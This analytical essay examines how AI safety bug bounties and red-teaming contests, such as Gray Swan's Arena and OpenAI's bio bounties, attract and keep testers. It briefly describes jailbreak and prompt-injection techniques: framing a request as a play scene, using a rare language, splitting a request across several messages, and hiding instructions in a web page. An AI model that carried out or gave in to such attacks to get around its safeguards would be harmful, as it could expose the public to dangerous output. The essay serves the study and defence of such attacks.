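Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs the longest series of contests. On its website, the Arena, people compete for prizes by getting AI models to break their rules. The first contest, in September and October 2024, had 631 participants, 25 models and $40,000 in prizes, according to Gray Swan. *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* (Dziemian, 2024) announced that winners would also get priority for jobs and internships at the company.

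A larger contest followed in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The prizes came to $171,800, divided as follows in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*:

| Reason for the prize | Total | Who could win |
|---|---|---|
| Most successful attacks | $86,000 | The top 40 in each of the first two rounds, the top 60 in the third, and the top 100 overall |
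| Any successful attack | $45,000 | Everyone, in proportion to their successes |
| First to make a model fail every task in a round | $25,800 | One person per model |
| Harmless requests that models wrongly refuse | $10,000 | The top 20 |
| A newcomer's first success | $5,000 | The first 50 newcomers, at $100 each |

According to Croft in *Agent Red-Teaming*, half the money went to people high in the rankings, but nearly 2,000 people took part. Only about 5% of them could place in the overall top 100. The shared pool and the newcomers' prizes gave everyone else something to aim for. Because there were new tasks each week, people who joined late could still do well in a later round.

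One rule gave participants a direct financial incentive to return. They had to earn at least $100 across all prizes to get paid, and smaller amounts carried over to future competitions. Someone who finished with $70 had to come back and earn another $30 to collect it. The rule could backfire if people felt the company was withholding money they had already earned.

The contest also included most of what Levermore recommends. AI judges assessed each attack immediately, and participants could appeal to human experts. Gray Swan told participants that their work would help developers secure AI models and help UK AISI with its research. The ten people with the most successful attacks could get fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. Participants had to keep their submissions private until 30 days after the contest, but could then presumably publish them as evidence of their skill.

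Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts by participants to attack 22 models, and about one in 29 succeeded (62,000 in total). These attacks also contributed to published research, since *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The contest offered a ranking, quick feedback, interviews and cash all at once, so we can't tell from its popularity which of them attracted people.

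Participants may also have reason to question Gray Swan's 2025 statement that it did not train its defenses on their attacks. A later Forbes article in Bosnian, *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, reports that the company uses data from the Arena to train its own products, including software that blocks harmful answers. The policy may have changed or may differ between contests, and people who volunteer partly for the public good would want to know which.

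HackAPrompt, a competing series, says it has awarded more than $100,000 and promotes AI red teaming as a career. It has also released every submission from one of its contests, so unsuccessful entrants can study what worked, which entrants to OpenAI's 2022 contest could not do.

### Do people come back to the Arena?

Gray Swan had run 19 challenges and paid over $1 million in prizes by December 2026, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Participation figures are available for several of them. NIST, the US standards agency, helped analyze the contest in the third row. The last row probably covers the November 2026 contest, though Gray Swan doesn't make this entirely clear.

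| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Attempts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2024 | 631 | 100,000 | About 160 |
| March–April 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | 1.8 million | About 900 |
| Attacks that hijack AI agents | Over 400 | Over 250,000 | About 600 |
| November 2026 (probably) | 4,508 | 5.7 million | About 1,260 |

The Arena can still attract many entrants, but that could be because it recruits new people rather than because earlier participants return. If all 631 participants in the first contest had returned for the 2025 one, they would have made up about a third of the entrants, but the total could have been the same if none had. The average number of attempts per participant doesn't show whether people returned either, because a few people may have made most of the attempts, and contests may count attempts differently.

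The first two large contests paid $63 and about $86 in prizes per participant. These figures are fairly close to Levermore's estimate of one participant per $50, even though he counted registered accounts rather than people who took part. They suggest that prizes of this size can attract enough people to a contest, but they don't show what makes people return for the next one.

Only 1,179 of the 4,508 people in the last row, or 26%, got a model to break its rules, and they averaged 133 successes each. The other 3,300 or so won little or nothing, so their return would be the best evidence about incentives other than money. Gray Swan could measure this by checking how many of them enter the next contest.

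Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that the Arena's community had grown to about 15,000 people, as measured on the chat service Discord, and had not shrunk. He said the company had worked hard to keep people engaged: "If we hadn't, it definitely would be shrinking."

The size of a Discord community is weak evidence of retention, since people can stay in one for years without reading it. Gray Swan now advertises more than 23,000 people, but that figure may not be Discord membership and could, for example, include everyone who has ever taken part. Fredrikson's admission that the community needs constant attention is more informative, because a company selling access to that community has little reason to make up such a сlaim, but he didn't say which efforts had worked.

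He did explain that people might leave because the task has changed. In 2024, most targets were chatbots, and the best participant was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking them. Models have since become harder to fool, and contests now involve AI agents that browse websites and use other software. Fewer people have the skills to attack these, so someone who did well in 2024 might quit in 2026, however good the leaderboard or feedback is.

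Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 alongside a $300,000 contest sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The new version has beginner challenges that stay open between competitions, certificates for completing training, and invitations for top performers to do real testing work. These additions seem well suited to the problem Fredrikson described, because they give people something to do between contests and help them keep up as the tasks get harder. It is too early to tell whether more people stay.

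In June 2025, Gray Swan launched *Proving Ground*, a set of weekly challenges that add to a participant's public record. Gray Swan (2025) said at the time that it had hired more than ten contractors, several full-time employees and some interns from the Arena. In another post, it said it had connected "dozens" of participants to contracts and jobs, which may include work outside Gray Swan.

These are the company's own figures, but they show that a small share of participants do get paid work. If "dozens" meant 40 people, that would be 2% of the number who entered the 2025 contest alone. The strongest participants may value a job less than access to a private arena, where vetted testers work under nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without their usual safeguards.

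Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the game company Blizzard, is one person known to have kept returning. He told Forbes that he started for fun, because he was skeptical of AI and found it amusing to watch models fail. In almost a year he entered more than 1,000 challenges and earned $10,000, which Forbes notes isn't much for a well-paid engineer.

As AI spread and people used it for serious crimes, Bettridge came to see the work as important. His case supports the idea that purpose can sustain effort, but he seems to have found that purpose in the news rather than in an organizer's explanation. He already had a job in security, so he may not have needed the Arena to find one. He is also just one enthusiast, and the article he appears in is about the company's new funding, so it would be much less likely to feature someone who quit after two evenings.

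### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

The public program that OpenAI opened in March 2026 partly answers its 2023 objection that safety problems are not discrete bugs. Attacks on AI agents must work at least 50% of the time to qualify, so one lucky result is not enough. OpenAI may also pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to harm and it could take specific steps to fix them. Researchers can therefore hope to see the flaws they report fixed, as in an ordinary security program.

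OpenAI's program pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The news site DIGIT found on Bugcrowd that the program rewarded two reports in its first few days, with an average payout of $500. There are no figures on whether anyone behind those reports sent anything else.

OpenAI names the teams that will triage reports in its announcement, but it doesn't promise a response time, public credit or permission to publish. The lack of a promised response time is notable because slow replies were the worst problem for the security hunters surveyed by Akgul and colleagues. The only other opportunity OpenAI mentions is to apply for occasional private campaigns on particular harms.

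OpenAI does more to encourage bug hunters in its separate security bounty, which had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Its security contact file links to a hall of fame and to security job openings. In November 2026, it added a loyalty program with five tiers and larger bonuses in the higher tiers. An exceptional critical finding can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

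OpenAI applied the new security rates to reports still awaiting an award, and promised to make up the difference for bounties it had paid in the previous 30 days. This is sensible, because hunters who expect the same next time will have less reason to hold back a finding until rates go up.

Higher pay for security flaws could draw skilled people away from safety work. A hunter who knows how to attack AI agents may be able to look for either kind of flaw, and the maximum security reward is more than 20 times the $7,500 reported for safety in March. Typical payouts were much closer when the safety program opened. According to DIGIT, security awards had averaged $591 over three months, against $500 for the first two safety awards. That gap has probably widened since, because the November increase, on average, more than quadrupled the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical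 security flaws.

### The biology bounties

OpenAI has also run a series of private bounties on biological risks. The task is to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets past a model's safeguards on every question in a fixed set. For GPT-5, in 2025, the set had ten questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team to get past the safeguards on all ten questions using several prompts (OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025)).

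A prize for the first success gives everyone else a reason to stop once someone wins. If 50 equally capable people competed for the $25,000, each could expect to win at most $500 on average, and less if they might all fail. OpenAI said it might make smaller awards for partial successes, which would help, but participants couldn't count on them.

The next version, for GPT-5.5, opened in April 2026 with a five-question test and the same top reward. People not accepted at first could join a later group without reapplying (OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the series into an ongoing program covering GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants to the GPT-5.5 bounty didn't have to apply again.

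This is one of the clearest attempts by an AI developer to keep the same testers from one model to the next. Busy testers might drop out if they had to apply again, and removing that step requires almost nothing of OpenAI. Testers can also reuse what they learned about earlier safeguards, although better safeguards could make that knowledge obsolete. OpenAI's announcements don't include how many people continued, and any increase would be hard to separate from the effect of the higher reward.

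Secrecy limits what OpenAI's bounty program for testing safeguards against biological weapons can offer besides money. Participants sign a nondisclosure agreement, which in the GPT-5 version covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. OpenAI has good reasons not to publish a working attack, but a tester who spends 100 hours without success gets no public evidence of skill to show an employer and can't learn much from others' attempts. Private feedback from OpenAI would therefore be more valuable to these testers than to those in a program with published reports.

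### Anthropic and Google

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting AI flaws, cites Anthropic's August 2024 announcement of an expanded model safety bounty. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks of its Claude models, according to DIGIT. OpenAI's top reward for GPT-5 was the same, so bounty hunters had little financial reason to prefer one company to the other.

Google opened a separate reward program for its AI products in October 2025, but the program excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, which Google handles through ordinary product feedback. Google's new policy of publishing reports that earn large rewards applies to its main program, which is a security bounty. A researcher who mainly wants to jailbreak Google's models and show others how may therefore find a contest more attractive than Google's own programs.

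Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have also sponsored the Arena. In the 2025 contest, the models were anonymous, and anyone who tried to identify them could be disqualified. Participants might attack both Claude and a Google model without knowing it. Any loyalty they developed would be to Gray Swan, and a developer that later opened its own program would have to recruit them again.

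## Which mechanisms carry over to AI safety bounties

The non-monetary rewards in security bounties mostly depend on how the company handles a report. A hunter can earn points, a reasoned reply or a job reference because someone at the company can reproduce the flaw, tell it apart from earlier ones, grade it, fix it and eventually let the hunter publish it. Each of these steps is harder when the flaw is in an AI model's behavior.

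### Five conditions that AI flaws often fail

A software flaw usually reappears when someone repeats the steps, but a model's answers to the same prompt can vary. If a model fails on 1% of attempts, a bounty hunter who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, and could submit only the failures. At the 2024 DEF CON contest, McGregor and colleagues logged every prompt and answer so the judges could also see the attempts in which the model didn't fail.

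A minimum success rate, such as the 50% that OpenAI requires for attacks on AI agents, helps only if there are enough trials. An attack that works 30% of the time has a 35% chance of meeting that threshold in four trials, but only a 5% chance in 20.

The developer must also test the same system the hunter tested. *FLARE-AI* gives the example of Claude, which people use in several versions and modes, through Anthropic's website and inside other companies' products. Most forms for reporting AI flaws ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

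It is harder to tell whether two reports describe the same flaw in an AI model than in ordinary software, because engineers often can't trace both reports to a faulty line of code. OLMo, the model at DEF CON, had a separate filter to catch harmful requests. While reviewing reports, the organizers discovered that the filter only sent these requests back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, rather than blocking an answer. Many reports came from this one setting, even though their prompts looked different.

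Security teams can grade flaws on a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The DEF CON judges had no comparable scale, and found that whether an answer was harmful could depend on the user's intentions or on local law and custom. Twitter's 2021 bias contest did have a scoring guide, which gave more points to harms that affected more people. Josh Kenway and colleagues, who studied bounties for such harms in a 2022 report for the Algorithmic Justice League, objected that this discourages people from looking for biases against small groups, such as trans people. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) recounts their objection.

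Companies also disagree about what counts as a flaw, and rankings and feedback don't help researchers whose findings a company won't accept. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Prompt injection, in which planted text hijacks a model, was in scope 71% of the time, but jailbreaks were in scope only 27% of the time and made-up answers 17%.

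Levermore worried most about the repair condition, which the next part covers. Repair also affects publication, because security hunters usually publish after a fix, when the details can do less harm. If the developer can't yet stop a jailbreak, people can still use it after it is published, and it may work on other companies' models too. But if it stays secret, users don't learn what the model gets wrong.

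### Why Levermore expected less success

In the report for Rethink Priorities, Levermore predicted that AI safety bounties would be less successful than security bounties, even relative to the size of the industry, mainly because companies can often patch security flaws quickly, while many AI problems can't be fixed until a later model. Hunters then don't see results, companies have less financial reason to take part, and it is hard to measure whether the program worked.

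He gave two other reasons. Harm from AI often falls on people outside the company, and the company itself may lose no money. Cybersecurity is also a bigger industry, with more resources to spend on platforms and other support for hunters.

Levermore wrote this in the first half of 2023, and it now seems somewhat too pessimistic about repair. Developers can change the filters around a model without retraining it. The OLMo team could have made its filter block answers outright, though the system might then have refused more harmless requests. Developers can also correct a model's documentation, as the OLMo team did during the event.

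For some systems, the hunter can also supply the fix. Kucenko and colleagues describe a design by Globus-Harris and colleagues for predictive models. A hunter identifies a group of people for whom the model does badly and submits a better model for that group. An algorithm checks the improvement on data the hunter hasn't seen and merges the new model into the original. This works only where the error rate can be measured, so it wouldn't help much with a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

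His point about outside harm has held up better. A company that leaks its customers' passwords will get complaints from them, but the victims of a scam that a model helped write may never know which model it was.

### Ranking by distinct weaknesses

A leaderboard can work for AI safety bounties if it stops counting successful prompts. Suppose Maya finds that a model gives forbidden advice whenever she phrases the request as a scene from a play. She uses this method to write 100 successful prompts on different subjects. Jonas finds three prompts that work for different reasons. One is in a rarely used language, one spreads the request over several messages, and one hides it in a web page that the model reads.

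The table compares two ways of counting and shows what each hunter would earn under the two DEF CON awards, assuming no cap applied and each weakness met the standard of proof.

| Scoring rule | Maya | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| One point per successful prompt | 100 | 3 |
| One point per distinct weakness | 1 | 3 |
| $50 per successful prompt | $5,000 | $150 |
| $500 per systematic flaw | $500 | $1,500 |

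Counting successes puts Maya far ahead, even though a simple program could have written most of her prompts by changing the topic. This scoring also gives her no reason to look for a second weakness. Counting distinct weaknesses instead puts Jonas ahead and encourages both of them to try something new.

But Jonas has proved less than Maya. Each of his prompts might have produced a rare bad answer, whereas her first ten or so prompts show that the weakness is general. He should have to run each prompt perhaps 20 times, and try variations, before his findings count as three weaknesses.

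Maya's other 90 prompts also have some value. Levermore thought that individual submissions would rarely make a system safer, but that developers could learn from how often each kind of attack appears. A program could give 10 points for each proven weakness and 0.1 for each further prompt that works, up to 2 points. Maya would then score 12 and Jonas 30, or slightly more with his variations.

Weighting by severity can still reverse the ranking. If Maya's trick produces instructions for poisoning someone and each of Jonas's three only gets the model to swear, a program might reasonably weight hers at 10 and his at 1 each. She would then lead by 10 to 3 before any bonus for extra prompts. Counting distinct weaknesses prevents padding, but people can still disagree about how much each one matters.

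Someone also has to decide whether two prompts exploit the same weakness. A practical test is whether the same fix would stop both. The developer may not know this until it tries a fix, so any grouping has to be provisional at first. If the developer pays per weakness, it saves money by treating several as one, while hunters earn more by splitting one into several. Publishing the rule and letting someone outside the company hear appeals would make the decisions easier to accept.

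Publishing scores would help too. Twitter announced how it would grade entries but didn't publish the winners' scores, which Kenway and colleagues called a missed opportunity. McGregor and colleagues suggest a public leaderboard of successful reports, and perhaps unsuccessful ones, so that newcomers can see what the judges accept. These examples may be more useful to beginners than the rankings.

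### Feedback when there is no repair

Feedback carries over most easily, because a developer can explain a decision without having fixed anything. The possible answers to a report have to change, though, because "resolved" doesn't describe a weakness that the developer has confirmed, partly blocked with a filter and left to fix in the next model.

A useful reply would tell the hunter whether the developer reproduced the behavior and how often, whether it belongs with an earlier weakness, and what the developer will do next. The developer might add a filter, change the documentation, use the examples to test the next model, or accept the risk. Even if the developer accepts the risk, the hunter will know not to spend more time on it.

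When a new model comes out, developers can also rerun a hunter's saved prompts and tell the hunter what changed, for example that an attack which worked in 18 of 20 trials now works in three. Security teams rarely need to follow up this way. Software could do most of the rerunning and reporting. The update would show the hunter that the report had some effect and give them a reason to look at the new model.

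Judging the original report takes more expertise. At DEF CON, the panel needed people who could tell whether a chemical formula was dangerous or a piece of legal advice was wrong. McGregor and colleagues advise a developer that can't judge reports about some use of its model to consider prohibiting that use and having the model refuse such requests. Kenway and colleagues argue that organizations need "digestive systems" to assess reports and act on them. A developer that opens a bounty without this capacity will mainly accumulate a backlog of reports.

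### Reporting one flaw to several developers

A researcher whose attack works on five companies' models may have to file five reports, each under different rules, and wait for each company to reply. *FLARE-AI*, published in June 2026, is the most developed proposal for addressing this problem. It compares 12 existing reporting systems and draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many researchers didn't know that the developers' reporting channels existed. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and there was little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

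Its proposed form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory. The hunter can then download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and public databases at once.

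The form follows 2025 work by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. It accepts reports of any behavior that violates a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, even if nobody acted maliciously or has been harmed yet. This definition suits AI better than one borrowed from security, though each developer can still decide that a report falls outside its program.

The system would save hunters a lot of repetitive work, and several organizations have agreed to connect to it. The team has only tested early versions with researchers, so it doesn't yet know whether the system leads people to report more flaws. A shared form also doesn't settle who should pay. If five developers receive the same report, each may prefer that another reward the hunter. They could agree in advance to split a bounty, or at least to each credit the hunter.

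### Purpose, with evidence that the work was used

Ethical appeals should work well for AI safety bounties, since the people at risk are often members of the public. But it is hard to show hunters that their work protected anyone when the fix is partial or a year away.

The choice of target affects whether participants believe their work will make a difference. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, praised Twitter's contest but noted that the company had opened up a fairly unimportant algorithm, its cropping tool. The systems that chose which posts and advertisements people saw stayed closed. Twitter had partly retired the cropping tool before the contest began. A participant who cared about bias could reasonably have wondered whether the work would change much.

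Specific evidence that a developer used their submissions would convince hunters more than a general statement about safety. A developer might announce that it had kept 400 prompts from the program to test its next model, and that the new model failed on 6% of them, compared with 70% before. It should not train the model on those prompts, or the improvement will look larger than it is. If the developer wants to train on submissions or sell products based on them, it should tell hunters before they start.

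A program can also pay for useful information that doesn't lead to an immediate fix, a suggestion Kucenko and colleagues trace to early work on bounties for AI. Paying for such information makes a company's appeal to purpose more believable, because a company that pays only for what it can patch right away seems to care mostly about getting its repairs done.

### Events with vetting, and some without

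In-person events may be even more useful for AI than for security, because hunters often have to learn what a convincing report looks like. At DEF CON, some people needed several conversations to learn this. But an event where people try to extract instructions for making a pathogen needs more control than one where they test a login page.

For sensitive work, an organizer has to select people for trustworthiness as well as skill. Levermore proposes testing applicants' ability, then checking for criminal records and past leaks of confidential information. Testers could work on supervised terminals, or in a secure room where they can study the model without being able to copy it. These checks will exclude some good testers, including people with criminal records from their youth.

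Less sensitive events can stay open. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs bias contests, has offered beginner, intermediate and advanced levels. Beginners in its first contest looked for gaps in a data set and wrote prompts to fill them, while advanced entrants built software to predict which prompts would cause trouble. Humane Intelligence dropped the beginner level for a contest on extremist propaganda because of the subject.

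Open entry doesn't by itself bring in the people whom AI harms most. In the bias contests that Kucenko and colleagues reviewed, the winners mostly had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI. Participants in a workshop on these contests also worried that queer testers might encounter harmful content or have their identities exposed. Organizers who want queer testers' help would have to offer them privacy and let them choose what they see.

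### References for people who can't publish

Testers who sign nondisclosure agreements, as in OpenAI's biology bounties, have no published reports to show an employer. The prospect of a job can still motivate them, but only if someone else can vouch for their work.

A confidential reference could describe a researcher's work to an employer without revealing the method. It might confirm that the person worked alone and found two of the five serious weaknesses that 40 testers identified in a month. This would be more informative than a leaderboard rank because it also shows how hard the task was for others.

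However, the developer would control a reference the hunter needs, and a hunter who disputes a payment or complains publicly might worry about losing it. The program's rules could promise a reference to anyone who meets a stated standard, or a platform could issue it instead. Platforms also depend on developers for business, so a written promise would still be useful even if a platform issued the reference.

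### Three kinds of program

Levermore recommends three kinds of AI safety bounty. The first invites the public to show that a model has dangerous abilities beyond those that earlier testers found, using thresholds set by an independent organization or a government. In the second, a panel at an AI company judges which problems deserve a prize. The third gives a small group of vetted testers access to a private system. The amounts in the table are his 2023 proposals, and the last row applies the five mechanisms to each kind of bounty.

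| | Public tests against thresholds | Panel-judged contest | Invitation-only testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Anyone | Anyone | About 20 people |
| Prizes | $1,000 to $1 million | $100 to $10,000 | Up to $100,000 |
| Expected cost, excluding staff | $500,000 | $50,000 | $260,000 |
| Mechanisms that fit best | Rankings and job referrals | Feedback and purpose | Events and confidential references |

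Fixed thresholds make rankings fairer because hunters know beforehand what counts. Organizers of AI prizes told Levermore that precise criteria also attract more talented people. But he expected nobody to win the top prizes, and most entrants would probably find nothing that qualified. He suggests also publishing some easier criteria for results that aren't new but show a talent for this kind of testing. Those would give many more people something to achieve and employers a way to find them.

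An independent organizer can confirm that a model has crossed a threshold, but can't change the model. To give researchers meaningful feedback, the organizer would need the developer to agree to respond within a set time.

Good explanations matter more in a panel-judged contest than in the others because entrants can't easily predict what the panel will value. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organization FAR AI, suggested to Levermore a variation in which a hunter first proposes a type of problem, such as a model flattering men more than women, and the organizer then names a prize for demonstrating it. The hunter gets feedback before doing most of the work and can drop an idea that nobody wants.

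The prizes in this kind of program would mostly attract people who would test models for fun anyway, which Levermore considered acceptable. Relying on them makes purpose and courteous replies more important, and it makes the program cheap enough to repeat.

Events and references suit invitation-only testing, but Levermore planned it as a one-week sprint. The organizer can retain testers only by inviting them back for the next model. A public program could supply replacements by moving its best hunters into the private program after vetting.

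### Dangerous discoveries

A leaderboard that gives the most points for the worst model behavior could encourage people to produce dangerous behavior. Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities, told Levermore he worried that hunters might share techniques that others could use. A hunter testing whether a model can run email scams might also send scam emails to real people.

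Alex Rice, then HackerOne's chief technology officer, replied that well-funded criminals will probably find such abilities anyway, and that bounties make it more likely that well-meaning people find them first. HackerOne sells bounty programs, but the argument is sound where discovery leads to a quick fix. It is weaker for AI, because finding a weakness first helps only if the developer can do something about it.

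A safer scoring rule would stop rewarding hunters once they have shown that the safeguard fails. For example, once a model begins to answer a question about making a toxin, getting the full recipe adds danger and proves little more. Programs could use harmless stand-in questions where possible and deduct points from hunters who go further than necessary.

Demands for proof can push researchers toward harmful or illegal acts. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, cite a case from the security company GitGuardian, which had reported leaked private keys. Triagers demanded proof that would have required an actual attack, then closed the reports without payment. With sexual images of children, even keeping the evidence can be a crime, and few of the systems reviewed in *FLARE-AI* warn hunters about this.

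Levermore recommends reviewing the risks every year and ending public bounties if models become too dangerous to test this way. It would be best to decide in advance what would trigger that, since organizers will find it hard to close a program with a thriving community.

### Recognition in exchange for silence

Developers could use recognition to keep embarrassing findings private. A hunter who would once have posted a jailbreak online may submit it quietly for a place in the hall of fame or an invitation to the next event. The public then misses what Levermore calls a warning shot, a visible failure that makes people take a risk seriously. He cites the strange conversations with Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot, that people published in early 2023. One of his contacts argued that these did very little harm and got policymakers interested in AI safety.

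Kenway and colleagues found that organizations with bounty programs typically have a right to keep reports secret, and that platforms tend to side with them. They recommend guaranteeing some form of public disclosure, according to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022). Levermore proposes that developers announce a disclosure policy before the contest, publish submissions by default, and explain publicly when they consider one too dangerous to release.

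Some secrecy is desirable because people sometimes post working attacks irresponsibly. A developer could publish the type of weakness, its severity and what was done about it, but leave out the prompt. The program should also set a date after which hunters can describe their work at that level of detail without permission and without losing their rank or references. Otherwise, a developer that can't repair a flaw could keep it secret indefinitely.

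### Whether AI developers will still need a crowd

Automated testing may eventually find most of what a crowd finds now, though the small trial of Globus-Harris and colleagues' design gives some reason for doubt. Among 83 students in 36 teams, those who combined their own analysis with automated methods did better than those who used algorithms alone. This is weak evidence about today's tools, because the trial involved prediction models and came before AI agents that can do much of that analysis themselves.

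People may still be better than software at thinking of what to look for. Keith Hoodlet, who won a US Defense Department contest, found that a model tended to assume superior officers were men and often answered "yes, sir!" Software could easily have run the test once someone had the idea.

For now, the flood of AI-written reports also makes crowdsourcing more expensive. Bugcrowd's queue grew by 334% in three weeks, according to Oyama and colleagues. Platforms have responded with limits on new accounts, deposits that spammers lose, and permanent bans.

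Oyama and colleagues model these rules as a cost to hunters but not to attackers, who never use the platform. When reporting becomes harder, some skilled hunters leave and attackers find more of the serious flaws first, but the company has fewer reports to process. In their main example, the number of expert hunters falls from about 26 to 9. If processing reports cost nothing, the company's total costs would rise by 9%. With a moderate processing cost, the savings nearly offset this increase, and above that the company gains. These numbers depend on assumed values and apply to a company that leaves its bounties unchanged.

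The point at which strict rules become profitable is higher for companies that would lose more from an attack. An AI developer may bear only part of the harm its model causes, so it could find strict rules profitable even when the public would be better off with more hunters. This is a reason to prefer rules that good hunters can easily meet, such as running a prompt 20 times, over rules that keep newcomers out.

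If automated systems take over most routine testing, a developer may want 30 people with unusual knowledge instead of 3,000 who can write jailbreaks. A public leaderboard would do little to keep a toxicologist or a speaker of a rare language. Quick answers from someone who understands the subject and an invitation to test the next model would probably do more to keep them.
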